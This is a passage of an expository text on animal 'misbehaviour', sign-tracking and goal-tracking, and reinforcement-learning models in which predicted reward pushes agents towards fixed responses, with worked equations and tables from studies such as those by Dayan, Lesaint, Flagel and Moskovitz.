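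Superstition explains the Brelands' other cases even less well. Food never followed dragging a capsule, and the chickens could not chase the ball until the cage was gone. Rooting eventually led to food, but carrying the coin straight to the bank led to it much sooner, so reward should have favoured carrying.

Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that one set of principles determines which behaviours an animal produces in a situation, before any of them has been rewarded, and that reward then eliminates the less successful ones. When food comes at a predictable time, the animal begins to behave in food-related ways shortly beforehand, whether or not this helps. Staddon and Simmelhag saw the same process in the Brelands' animals. Their proposal explains why the intruding behaviour is related to food and why animals of one species tend to share it. But it doesn't easily explain the pigs, because rooting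 delayed their food and reward should therefore have eliminated it. It can explain the pigs' rooting only if the expectation of food produced the behaviour faster than the delays could eliminate it.

### The coin as a signal for food

Each coin came before food, so the pig could have learned that coins predict food, just as a pigeon learns that a lit key does. The coin would then be a conditioned stimulus, and rooting at it would be a Pavlovian response. In the simplest version of this idea, called stimulus substitution, the animal treats the signal as it would treat the food.

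Unlike superstition, this explains both the behaviour of the baseball chickens and why the trouble came after the task was learned. The chickens had never touched the moving ball, but they had seen it before many of their meals, so they could have learned to treat it as food. An animal trained to deposit coins has to succeed at the task before coins can become a signal for food, so its success produces the competing behaviour. Burgos (2015), in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, points out that some such learning must be involved, because the animals directed their innate behaviour at objects that were not food. Calling the behaviour instinctive does not explain how a wooden coin came to trigger it or why it displaced the trained response.

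Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978), in *A study of misbehavior*, reproduced part of the effect in the laboratory. Their rats had to obtain ball bearings and drop them into a hole to earn food or water. Many were slow to deliver the balls and often tried to chew them first. Delivery tended to take longer for food than for water, and longer still with nylon balls. The same rats took part in four experiments, and a fifth with new rats gave similar results. Boakes and colleagues concluded that two relations competed: the ball predicted the reward, which encouraged chewing, while dropping the ball produced the reward, which encouraged letting go.

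Their results fit stimulus substitution only partly. Burgos reports that the researchers had expected a larger difference between food and water if the rats were simply treating the ball as the reward. Stimulus substitution also doesn't explain why the ball's material mattered. Nylon may just be more pleasant to chew.

Boakes and colleagues varied the rats' hunger and thirst by depriving them for different periods and feeding them different amounts beforehand. They detected no effect on delivery times, although other measures of performance changed. The claim that hunger makes misbehaviour worse therefore rests on what the Brelands observed in animals such as their pigs. Boakes and colleagues could not explain why earlier researchers whose animals worked for tokens had not reported the problem.

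In 1982, Timberlake, Wahl and King tested more directly whether a signal for food was enough to cause misbehaviour. In one of their experiments, which Burgos describes, a ball bearing came before food and the rats did not have to do anything with it. After only about five pairings, they began to handle it as if it were food. Misbehaviour towards an object can thus arise without a trained task for it to disrupt. In two other experiments, rats had to touch the ball to get food. They gnawed, pawed, nosed and carried it, which delayed their meals.

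### Feeding as an organised system

Rats chase a rolling ball bearing that predicts food pellets, seize it, carry it off and turn it in their forepaws, much as they would an insect. They do not treat the pellets the same way, since these arrive in a tray and need no chasing. Stimulus substitution, the theory that animals respond to a signal for food as they respond to the food itself, therefore does not easily explain the behaviour.

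William Timberlake and colleagues developed an alternative called the behaviour-systems account. On this view, an animal comes to the experiment with an organised system for getting food, which includes sensitivity to particular kinds of object, ready-made movements and limits on what learning can change. A signal for food activates whichever part of the system it suits. A small rolling object suits the part that deals with moving prey, so the rat hunts it. This would explain why chickens that had simply pecked stationary capsules off the slide began to grab and shake them once the capsules rolled.

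The account would be too flexible if researchers inferred an animal's feeding system from the same misbehaviour they wanted to explain. Timberlake and Washburne (1989) avoided this in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey* by first ranking seven rodent species by how much animal food they ate, according to field reports. They then dropped a live cricket into the cages of six animals of each species, few of which had ever met prey. Afterwards they tested four other animals of each species with a rolling ball bearing. For ten days food arrived as the ball left the chamber, whatever the animal did. For the next twelve days food came only if the animal touched the ball. The table lists the species from most to least carnivorous.

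| Species | Killed the cricket | Touched the ball when touching was unnecessary | Went to the food tray when touching was unnecessary | Touched the ball when this earned food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 7.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| California mouse | 100% | 10% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 12.5% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 65% | 42.5% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 5% | 52.5% | 5% |
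| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 2.5% | 70% | 7.5% |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

*The last three columns give the average percentage of trials towards the end of each stage.*

Species that eat more prey were much more likely to learn to touch the ball for food. Many also handled it as they handled crickets. California mice, for example, stretched out their paws as they lunged and bit at both, and struck at both with their forepaws. The innate tendency helped these animals because they only had to touch the ball, but it hinders an animal that has to let go of an object.

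Unexpectedly, when the ball merely predicted food, most species used it as a signal to go to the food tray and seldom touched it. Rats in the earlier experiments had hunted the ball. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that the balls may have come too close together or been too large and heavy to pass for prey, but did not test either idea. Even an animal with the relevant instincts therefore does not always handle a signal for food as if it were food. The samples were small, and fear may explain the cotton rats' scores, since they hardly moved or ate once the balls or crickets had appeared.

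### Why the decline took weeks

None of these accounts explains the pigs' slow decline very well. Timberlake, Wahl and King's rats began handling the ball after about five pairings with food, while the pigs worked well for weeks or months before they slowed down. The coins may have been poorer signals of food, because a pig carried four or five of them for each meal and had coins in view for much of the session. That could have slowed the learning, but nobody has reported testing this in pigs.

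It is also unclear why the decline continued. Once a pig began to root, more time passed between picking up a coin and eating. A signal normally weakens as the delay before the food it predicts grows, so the rooting should have weakened too, and the pig should have sped up again. The Brelands described no recovery.

Burgos simulated the competition between the two kinds of response in three small neural networks. All three used the same learning rule and differed only in how the unit for innate behaviour affected the unit for the trained response. The network in which it inhibited the trained response obtained 15 per cent of the available rewards. The network in which it excited the trained response obtained 60 per cent, and the network with no connection between the units obtained 100 per cent. These results support the idea that misbehaviour reduces rewards when it blocks the trained response,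 as clutching a coin prevents an animal from dropping it. But Burgos had first paired the surroundings 100 times with each network's own reward, which stood for food, water or a mate, and all three networks misbehaved from the start of the task. The simulation therefore reproduced the interference but not the period of good performance that preceded it in the pigs.

Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons come closer to that time course. One bird kept its head in the feeder for seven sessions before it switched to pecking the wall, and another did not start pecking until its twenty-eighth session, although the schedule had not changed. Innate feeding behaviour can therefore appear late and displace an established habit. However, the switch was sudden, and the birds lost no food by it, since the grain came whatever they did. In the rat experiments the animals did delay their own food, but the main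 evidence for a slow decline that also loses the animal food is still the Brelands' description of their pigs.

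## A model in which predicted reward triggers a fixed response

An ordinary reward-trained program would not repeat the mistake of the Brelands' pigs, or of a pigeon that keeps pecking when pecking cancels its grain. Dayan and colleagues show this with a very simple learner on an omission schedule. They then make the learner misbehave by adding a fixed response triggered by predicted reward.

Whenever the key lights up, the learner either withholds its peck, which earns a reward of 1, or pecks, which earns nothing. It stores a value *q* for each action. Both values start at 0, and after each trial the value of the action just taken moves a fraction *η* of the way towards the reward it earned. The learner chooses by the rule

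*p*(withhold) = *σ*(*μ*[*q*(withhold) − *q*(peck)])

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The function *σ* turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1, and large negative numbers come close to 0. The steepness *μ* determines how reliably the learner picks the action with the higher value.

At first the two values are equal, so the learner withholds on half of the trials. As the values approach 1 and 0, the probability of withholding approaches *σ*(*μ*), which is 0.993 if *μ* is 5. The learner eventually gets about 99 per cent of the food, and it misses the rest only because the rule keeps its choices slightly random.

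The learner can also predict reward from the light without behaving any differently. Let *v* be this prediction, which moves towards the reward *r* on every trial:

*v* ← *v* + *η*(*r* − *v*)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and TD learning reduces to it when a trial has only one step. Subtracting *v* from an action's value gives the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the average outcome. Subtracting the same *v* from both actions' values doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't change the choice.

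### Adding a push towards the key

Dayan and colleagues then assume that predicted reward pushes the learner towards pecking, whatever pecking has led to in the past. They give this push a share *w* of the control over behaviour and leave the remaining 1 − *w* to the learned advantages. The two actions now compete with these scores:

withhold: (1 − *w*)[*q*(withhold) − *v*]

peck: (1 − *w*)[*q*(peck) − *v*] + *wv*

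Only the difference between the scores matters, so the choice rule becomes

*p*(withhold) = *σ*(*μ*{(1 − *w*)[*q*(withhold) − *q*(peck)] − *wv*})

If *w* is 0, the model is the same as the ordinary learner. If *w* is above 0, the last term makes pecking more likely, and the term grows with the reward the learner expects.

One can work out where this learner settles. In the long run *q*(withhold) is 1 and *q*(peck) is 0. The prediction *v* equals the probability of withholding, *p*, because food comes on exactly those trials on which the learner withholds. The rule then reads

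*p* = *σ*(*μ*[1 − *w* − *wp*])

For example, with *μ* = 5 and *w* = 0.8, the equation becomes *p* = *σ*(1 − 4*p*), so *p* is about 0.376. The other rows of the table follow from the same equation. Dayan and colleagues simulated the learner with *w* at 0.2 and 0.8.

| Share of control given to the push (*w*) | Equation at rest, with *μ* = 5 | Trials on which the learner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* = *σ*(5) | 99.3% |
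| 0.2 | *p* = *σ*(4 − *p*) | 95.5% |
| 0.67 | *p* = *σ*(1.67 − 3.33*p*) | 50% |
| 0.8 | *p* = *σ*(1 − 4*p*) | 37.6% |
| 1 | *p* = *σ*(−5*p*) | 23.5% |

Even when *w* is 1 and the consequences of pecking have no influence, the learner withholds on almost a quarter of trials. The model reproduces the on-and-off pecking of the purely classical account, in which too much pecking destroys the signal that drives it.

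When *w* is 0.8, making the learner more decisive by raising *μ* from 5 to 50 worsens the problem. Withholding falls from 38 to about 27 per cent because the learner follows the stronger influence more consistently.

The model is a demonstration, and Dayan and colleagues did not fit it to data from pigeons. With *μ* at 5, a *w* of about 0.3 would match the birds that almost stopped pecking under omission, and a *w* of about 0.85 would match those that lost two-thirds of their grain. Since changing *w* alone can reproduce nearly the whole range of results, agreement with any single experiment is weak evidence for the model. The model does show that adding one term is enough to make a competent learner act in ways that lose it reward.

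### Why success strengthens the push

Suppose the learner withholds on the first trial and gets its food. With a learning rate of 0.1, *q*(withhold) and *v* both rise from 0 to 0.1. If *w* is 0.2, the probability of withholding on the next trial rises from 0.50 to 0.57, as expected after a reward. If *w* is 0.8, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43, because the reward raised the prediction and the value of withholding equally, but the prediction has four times the weight. In the same way, each meal that an animal earns with a coin would strengthen the push towards the coin.

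But the simulations do not reproduce the pigs' slow decline. With *w* at 0.8, the learner starts at 50 per cent and never performs well, because its prediction and its action values grow together. A decline would require the prediction to form more slowly than the action values. If *q*(withhold) had already reached 1 while *v* was still 0, the learner would withhold on *σ*(1), or 73 per cent, of trials, then fall to 38 per cent as the prediction formed. This would fit the pigs if coins were slow to become signals for them, but that has not been tested.

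The model does not explain why the pigs did not recover. Rooting delays the food but does not prevent it, so the urge to root would persist only if a delay of several minutes reduced the food's value to the pig very little.

Dayan and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gradual worsening, which they did not simulate. While an animal still relies on model-based control, it can work out that handling the coin delays the food, which should make the handling easier to suppress. Once habit takes over, the stored preference for the trained response competes directly with the push and may lose. They propose testing this with brain lesions known to shift the balance between goal-directed action and habit. If they are right, lesions that keep an animal goal-directed should also protect it from drift.

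Evidence from people suggests the opposite. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, analysed the choices of 314 people who saw coloured shapes and could press a key or refrain. Pressing for one shape, or refraining for another, earned money 75 per cent of the time. People were less accurate when they had to refrain, as expected if predicted reward pushes people to act, but this bias shrank during the session.

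In Dorfman and Gershman's own model, *w* changes with experience because it is the learner's current estimate of the probability that its actions don't affect reward. As this predicts, the bias was somewhat stronger in a condition that gave people less control. An omission schedule gives the animal complete control over the reward, so this *w* should fall towards 0 and pecking should die out. That fits the pigeons that nearly stopped, but the pigs did the reverse. Dorfman and Gershman left omission schedules to future work, and 40 trials with each shape are few compared with the pigs' weeks of carrying coins.

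### A push that acts at a distance

A push towards signals of reward could distort a whole sequence of actions, as well as a single act like pecking a key. Dayan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated maze of 8 by 12 squares. Food lies just inside an n-shaped fence, and the agent already knows the best route to it from every square. They then switch on a light elsewhere in the maze. The agent associates the light with food, and the simulation adds a push to approach it.

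When *w* is small, the agent still goes to the food. When *w* is large, it heads for the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, the result depends on where the agent starts. It will probably visit the light first if it starts within a certain region around the light, and this region grows as *w* increases. With the same settings, an agent can therefore go to the food first from one side of the maze and to the light first from the other. Presumably it goes on to the food after reaching the light, so the light may only delay it.

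Dayan and colleagues argue that both parts of the animal value the same things, so such an agent does not have two conflicting goals. But the Pavlovian part has only a small, rigid set of actions for getting those things, mostly approach and withdrawal. For example, a light that works as a conditioned reinforcer is equally valuable to an animal when it presses a lever to turn the light on and when it walks up to the light. If this is right, an animal's attachment to a proxy need not involve a mistaken goal.

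Real approach responses may be cruder than the simulated one. The agent's route to the light takes account of the fence, but the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that dogs sometimes ignore a fence with food behind it. A dog ran round the fence and ate when he released it far away, but ran straight at the food and failed to reach it when he released it close by.

### The prediction and the response

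The prediction *v* comes from an ordinary learning rule and is correct, since it settles at the true average reward. The misbehaviour comes from the term *wv* in the score for pecking. Dayan and colleagues added this term themselves to represent a response supplied by evolution. The learning rule doesn't produce the term or determine that it applies to pecking.

If predicted reward instead pushed the learner towards withholding, the equation at rest would be *p* = *σ*(1 + 4*p*) for *w* = 0.8, and the learner would withhold on 99 per cent of trials rather than 38. The learning rule, the schedule and the strength of the push would be unchanged. Dayan and colleagues observe that a push in the right direction also speeds learning, which is why trainers find autoshaping useful.

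In Hershberger's experiment with newborn chicks, which Dorfman and Gershman describe, the fixed response of approaching food took the animals in the wrong direction. A cup of food moved away from the chicks as they approached it, and they had to walk away from it to get the food. The chicks struggled to learn this. An ordinary reward learner would learn to walk away from the cup as easily as toward it, since walking is equally hard in either direction.

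Training a program by TD learning is therefore not, on its own, a reason to expect this kind of misbehaviour. In an actor-critic program, the critic's prediction affects behaviour through the error calculated after an action, and that error makes actions that lose reward less likely. The prediction would trigger a particular action directly only if someone built that connection or training produced it in some other way.

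### Artificial agents with a built-in response

Some engineers have deliberately built programs in which a prediction triggers a fixed response. In the simplest form, the program responds whenever its prediction of some event rises above a threshold. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) call this Pavlovian control in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*. The program's response stays the same, and learning changes only when it occurs.

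Pilarski and colleagues used such a response as a message between partners. In their task, a decision-maker tries to collect occasional rewards while avoiding a hazard that comes at certain times. A program learns to predict the next hazard and sends a one-bit signal when its prediction crosses the threshold. The decision-maker was another learning program in some experiments and a person in virtual reality in others. The signalling program learned quickly, and the method required few assumptions about the receiver. Performance depended on how the program represented time, and moments it could not tell apart caused different problems for people than for machines. Because the fixed response was only a signal, the receiver could learn how to act on it, and a poor signal did not necessarily force a poor action.

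In other designs, the push acts directly on movement. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, simulated four agents searching a building for a radio transmitter. Doorways and windows ("gates") tend to lead to better reception, and satellite positioning fails in some areas. Each agent learns action values and, separately, a TD prediction of reward for every position. The choice rule adds the size of this prediction to the score of a move into a gate and subtracts it from the score of a move into an area without positioning. Shan and colleagues had to tie the push to particular moves because a bonus shared by all moves would cancel out, as *v* does in the ordinary learner.

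Over 40 simulated runs, agents with the push became competent in fewer training episodes than agents that relied on learned action values alone. When both kinds of agent could also plan ahead, those with the push kept well clear of areas where positioning was unavailable, while the others skirted the edges of those areas. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain over 60 runs of a closely related task, along with more direct routes.

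Neither study tested a case in which the push worked against the reward. In Shan and colleagues' study, agents earned 8 points for entering a gate from an area of poor reception and lost 8 for entering an area without positioning. The push favoured the same moves, so it sped up behaviour the agents would have learned from the reward anyway. A counterpart to the omission schedule would deduct points for entering gates after training and measure how long the agents kept entering them.

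*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows the drawbacks more clearly. Its simulated agents have a built-in tendency to withdraw from predicted pain. In one grid, the goal was worth 1 and each painful square carried a penalty of 0.1. As *w* rose to 0.5, the agents accumulated less pain during 1,000 episodes of learning but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 they did badly on both measures. They wandered instead of heading for the goal, and because an episode ended only at the goal, they kept accumulating pain.

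The push caused a subtler problem in a T-shaped maze. One arm held a reward of 0.1, and the other held a reward of 1 behind a painful patch that subtracted at least 0.5. After discounting, the larger reward was a slightly better choice, and agents without the push chose the two about equally often. The stronger the push, the less the agents learned about the value of the squares leading to the larger reward, because they seldom went there. In the omission model, the learner pecks even though it has learned the true value of each action. In the maze, the push also stops the learner from getting the experience that would correct it.

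Mahajan and colleagues got better results by letting *w* follow the average size of recent prediction errors, which made the agent cautious while its surroundings were unfamiliar and less cautious later. This agent was almost as safe as one with *w* fixed at 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. The push never disappeared, because one move in ten went astray at random and kept producing prediction errors, so *w* settled at 0.42.

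### Persistence without a built-in response

An agent can also keep making a response that no longer pays when nobody has wired that response to a prediction of reward. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent from two neural networks. The control network chooses the actions and learns from reward by an actor-critic method. The default network learns only to imitate the control network, and noise in its connections keeps it simple. Training then maximises

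reward − *α* × (departure of the control network from the default) − *β* × (complexity of the default)

The departure is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The design is meant to help the agent generalise. In tests of navigation and simulated walking, agents that stayed near a simple default learned related new tasks faster.

The same penalty produces habits. Moskovitz and colleagues gave the agent a choice between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 on half of the trials, and resting, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, they removed the reward for pressing and left the reward for resting unchanged. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it still pressed the lever 750 trials after the change. Disabling the default network weakened this effect.

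A short calculation shows why. For a given default, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the default probability of each action by e^(reward/*α*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Moskovitz and colleagues set *α* to 0.1. Suppose that after long training the default is to press on 99 per cent of trials. Resting earns 0.1, so its 1 per cent is multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the best compromise is still to press on 97 per cent of trials. After brief training the default might be to press on only half of trials, and the best compromise would then be to press on 27 per cent. In the real agent the default also changes, gradually coming to match the new behaviour, so the habit eventually fades.

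This agent persists because it is penalised for departing from a well-practised policy, and it would persist whether or not anything signalled reward. Developers penalise language models in a similar way for moving away from an earlier version of themselves, though that version is usually fixed, while this agent's default policy keeps learning. An observer who saw only an agent pressing a useless lever therefore could not tell whether the cause was a Pavlovian response or a penalty for departing from habit.

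The two explanations make different predictions about practice. If habit is responsible, more training should produce more persistence. Moskovitz and colleagues cite animal experiments that show this, and report that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area associated with habit, partly prevents the effect. The effect has been harder to find in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments in which some participants practised a rewarded key press for three days. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they cut back as much as participants with less practice.

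Habit also cannot explain how a response begins. Williams and Williams put some pigeons on the omission schedule from the start, and these birds began to peck even though pecking had never earned them grain.

The explanations differ most clearly on whether responding persists more when reward stops completely or under an omission schedule. In the model of Dayan and colleagues, *v* falls to 0 once food no longer follows the light, so the push disappears, whereas under omission it survives. A habit instead persists more when reward stops completely than under omission. Moskovitz and colleagues also specified an omission version of their task, in which resting earns an average reward of 0.6. At that rate, even the agent whose default presses on 99 per cent of trials would do best to press on only about 20 per cent, because keeping the habit now forfeits too much reward.

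Townsend and Smith compared the two procedures in rats and got mixed results. Lever presses fell by similar amounts under both, which matches neither predicted order. But the rats stayed interested in the lever only under omission, as expected of a response to predicted reward.

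## Why some animals chase the signal and others go to the food

In Dayan and colleagues' model, the modeller sets how strongly predicted reward pushes the learner towards the key. Real animals differ greatly in how strongly they are pushed, even after the same training, and researchers have used these differences in rats to investigate what causes the push.

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues placed rats in a chamber with a food tray in one wall and a retractable lever beside it. About every 90 seconds, the lever slid out and lit up for eight seconds. As it withdrew, a pellet dropped into the tray, whatever the rat had done. Some rats sign-tracked, staying with the lever until it withdrew and then fetching the pellet. Others goal-tracked, running to the tray as soon as the lever appeared and putting their heads in before the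 pellet came. Rats for which the lever and pellets came at unrelated times did neither.

*Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) introduced a score for sorting the rats. It averages three comparisons between lever and tray: how often the rat touches each, on what share of trials it does so, and how soon. A rat that presses the lever 30 times and enters the tray 10 times, for example, gets (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5 on the first comparison. Scores range from close to +1 for a rat interested only in the lever to close to −1 for one interested only in the tray. Meyer and colleagues counted rats at 0.5 or above as sign-trackers and rats at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers, though they call these limits somewhat arbitrary. Of 1,878 rats, 35 per cent were sign-trackers, 30 per cent were goal-trackers and the rest fell in between.

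These proportions vary between suppliers, and even between batches from one supplier. They also depend on the signal, since rats that hear a sound before food go only to the tray.

### Knowing that food is coming and wanting the signal

Flagel and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two lines of rats, one bred over about twenty generations to move around a lot in an unfamiliar place and the other to move around little. The active line reliably sign-tracks, and the inactive line reliably goal-tracks. Both lines developed their responses at about the same rate over twelve sessions, so Flagel and colleagues concluded that the lever predicted food equally well for both.

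That evidence is indirect, since it compares visits to a lever with visits to a tray. But goal-trackers clearly learn that the lever signals food. Meyer and colleagues found that, with training, goal-trackers visited the tray more and more while the lever was extended, and less and less between trials.

Flagel and colleagues tested whether the rats also wanted the lever by giving them two holes to poke their noses into. A poke into one hole brought out the lever for two seconds, a poke into the other did nothing, and no food came from either. Both lines preferred the hole that produced the lever, so the lever was a conditioned reinforcer for both, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers. In two studies that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, the correlations between a rat's score and its nose-poking were 0.62 and 0.64, so the score accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in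 nose-poking.

Psychologists call this attractiveness "incentive salience". A signal with incentive salience attracts the animal, motivates it to work for the signal itself, and spurs it to seek the reward. "Wanting" in this sense describes behaviour and need not involve a conscious desire. A signal can predict reward without having much incentive salience, as the lever does for a goal-tracker.

Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region important for motivation. Over six sessions, the sign-trackers' response to the lever grew and their response to the pellet shrank, as a TD error should. In the goal-trackers, the pellet kept triggering dopamine release, and the response to the lever did not reliably grow. The team tested only five rats from each line, but eleven ordinary rats showed the same two patterns. *Sign Tracking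 and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* reports a partly similar difference in single neurons of the same region, where firing when food was delivered fell markedly in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers.

In another experiment, other rats from the two lines received flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of their first seven sessions. Neither line responded normally under the drug. In the eighth session, without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray about as readily as goal-trackers never given it. They had evidently learned that the lever signaled food, but the drug had kept them from showing it. The sign-trackers approached neither the lever nor the tray. Flagel and colleagues concluded that rats need dopamine to learn sign-tracking but not to learn goal-tracking.

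The drug experiment tested each response in only one line of rats, and the lines differ in other ways. For instance, the sign-tracking line is more sensitive to drugs that act on dopamine. So the result shows that some rats can learn what a signal means without normal dopamine, but not that every rat can.

### A planner and a learner that values features

*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) explains these results with a model that has two learning systems. One is a planner, which learns where the food is and which action leads to which situation, and works out the best route. The other learns from TD errors, but it stores values for single features, such as the lever or the tray, rather than for whole situations. An action takes on the value of the feature it is aimed at, so going to the tray has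 the same stored value whether or not the lever is out.

The model adds the two systems together to give each action a score:

score(*a*) = (1 − *ω*)*A*(*a*) + *ωV*(*f*(*a*))

Here *A*(*a*) is the planner's estimate of how much worse the action is than the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. *V*(*f*(*a*)) is the value of the feature the action is aimed at, and *ω* is the weight given to features. The simulated rat is more likely to take actions with higher scores. It becomes a sign-tracker when *ω* is large and a goal-tracker when *ω* is small.

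The mixture works only if the two systems favor different actions. Lesaint and colleagues also tried combining a planner with an ordinary TD learner, which stores a value for each action in each situation, and this version could not produce sign-trackers. A calculation with settings from another paper shows why. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues, 2019) multiplies a reward by 0.8 for each step of delay. A rat that goes straight to the tray needs three steps: go to the tray, investigate it, eat. A rat that visits the lever first needs four. If the pellet is worth 1, the tray route is worth 0.8², or 0.64, and the lever route 0.8³, or 0.51. The planner calculates these values by looking ahead, and the ordinary learner reaches them by trial and error. Both give the tray route a value 0.13 higher, so every mixture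 of them does too.

The feature learner learns different values because the tray is always present. Rats check it between trials and find it empty, which the model represents by lowering the tray's value after every trial. The lever is out only when food is about to come, so its value is not lowered in this way.

Suppose a simulated rat always visits the lever first. In Cinotti and colleagues' version of the model, each meal moves the tray's value 3 per cent of the way towards 1. If the wait for the next trial removes 10 per cent of that value, the tray's value is only about 0.21 when the lever next appears, while the lever's value settles at about 0.67. The table shows how much higher the lever route then scores than the tray route.

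| Weight on the second system (*ω*) | Planner with an ordinary learner | Planner with a feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.46 |

*A negative number means that the simulated rat prefers the tray, and a positive number that it prefers the lever.*

The model also accounts for the dopamine results. A simulated goal-tracker attends to the tray, whose estimated value is always too low, so every pellet is better than predicted and the error at the pellet never disappears. A simulated sign-tracker attends to the lever, and its error moves from the pellet to the lever as usual. Blocking dopamine removes the TD errors that the feature learner needs, but the planner keeps learning without them. Lesaint and colleagues chose the model's settings to match only the rats' approach behaviour, then used the same settings to simulate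 the dopamine and drug experiments. The agreement is therefore more impressive than if they had adjusted the model to each result.

### Testing the model on pigeons and on the time between trials

Lesaint and colleagues later applied the model to pigeons on the omission schedule. With *ω* at 0.9, the simulated birds kept pecking and lost almost half of their food. With *ω* at 0.2, they soon learned not to peck. The model also explains why pigeons moved their pecks to the harmless second key. The planner assigns equal value to approaching either key, since both routes can lead to food equally fast. But food follows the harmless key even when the bird pecks it, so that key gains the higher value. When the keys swap roles, their values soon swap too.

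The 2006 model cannot easily reproduce this, because its builders would have to decide for each new key whether pecking it counts as the fixed response and how strong the push towards it should be. A feature learner gets the strength of each attraction from experience.

Feature values can explain which object attracts the bird, but not why it pecks the object rather than just standing near it. Lesaint and colleagues had to build that bias into their simulation of the pigeons by assuming that the key's value counts towards pecking the key but not towards refraining from pecking it. Otherwise the value would cancel out of the choice. They also acknowledge that the pigeon results do not require a planner, because an ordinary learner in its place would have given similar results.

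Under the rat model, shortening the time between trials should produce more goal-tracking, because rats would make fewer of the empty visits that reduce the tray's value. *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (Lee, Gentry and colleagues, 2018) compared short and long intervals. According to Cinotti and colleagues, the rats in that study sign-tracked more when the intervals were long, as predicted, and released more dopamine when the pellet arrived. In the calculation above, if a short interval removes only 1 per cent of the tray's value instead of 10, the tray is worth about 0.75, which is more than the lever.

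This successful prediction supports the model only moderately. Earlier studies, including one on pigeons by Terrace and colleagues, had already found weaker or slower sign-tracking with short intervals. A longer wait might simply make each pairing of signal and food more effective. Cinotti and colleagues also point out that the effect comes entirely from the feature learner, so it is not evidence that rats combine a feature learner with a planner.

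The original model could not explain the larger dopamine response to the pellet after long intervals until Cinotti and colleagues changed it so that eating a pellet updates the value of the tray. Late in training, Lee and colleagues' rats with short intervals tended to visit the tray during the first four seconds of the signal and the lever during the last four. But when Cinotti and colleagues extended the model to allow two visits per trial, it predicted more visits to the tray in the second half. They suggest that the rats turned to the lever because its value was still uncertain, but they did not build this into the model.

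Lesaint and colleagues proposed removing the food tray between trials as a cleaner test. This would prevent the empty visits without changing the time between meals. If the model is right, the dopamine response to the pellet should then disappear in goal-trackers.

The fixed weight is also a simplification, because the balance between signal and food can shift within a single animal. In several studies, goal-tracking became less common as training continued. Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023), in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance*, trained sign-tracking rats on an omission schedule until they had learned to press the lever less. Blocking one type of acetylcholine receptor in the nucleus accumbens core then made the rats attend less to the lever and more to the food.

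### A rival model with one kind of error

*Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* (Kaveri and Nakahara, 2014) explains the same rats' behavior without a planner. In its model, the prediction of food has two parts. One is attached to the lever and draws the rat to it. The other is attached to the memory of food that the lever evokes, and draws the rat to the tray. A single TD error, calculated from the whole prediction, trains both parts. The memory forms by simple association, without any TD error.

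The simulated rats differ only in how fast they learn in these two ways. Sign-trackers have a learning rate of 0.2 for TD errors and 0.01 for the association, and goal-trackers have the reverse. Because goal-trackers learn so slowly from TD errors, they keep being surprised by the pellet, and their dopamine response to it persists. With both rates at 0.1, the simulated rat prefers the tray at first and later the lever, as Flagel and colleagues had seen in the intermediate group of real rats.

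The models explain the goal-trackers' behaviour after the drug differently. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, the planner had learned the task during the seven drugged sessions, so the rat should have gone to the tray from the first trial without the drug. In Kaveri and Nakahara's model, only the memory of food had formed by then, and the prediction still had to grow, though quickly, during the eighth session. Flagel and colleagues reported averages for whole sessions, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but a record of the first few trials might.

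To separate goal-directed action from habit, Kaveri and Nakahara suggest reducing the food's value. A planner should then lose interest in the tray at once. The results so far are mixed. Cinotti and colleagues cite one study in which devaluing the food reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking, which fits Lesaint and colleagues' model. In another, by Derman and colleagues, sign-tracking did fall, but there were no goal-trackers for comparison. Even a learner that doesn't plan can adjust fairly quickly in such a simple task once it has experienced the devalued food.

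Derman and colleagues also found that rats that had first learned to go to the tray at a sound did not develop sign-tracking to a lever. This looks like blocking, and it fits a model with one shared prediction error better than one with two separate systems. Cinotti and colleagues reply that the rats may all have been feature learners that happened to be going to the tray.

### The dispute over dopamine

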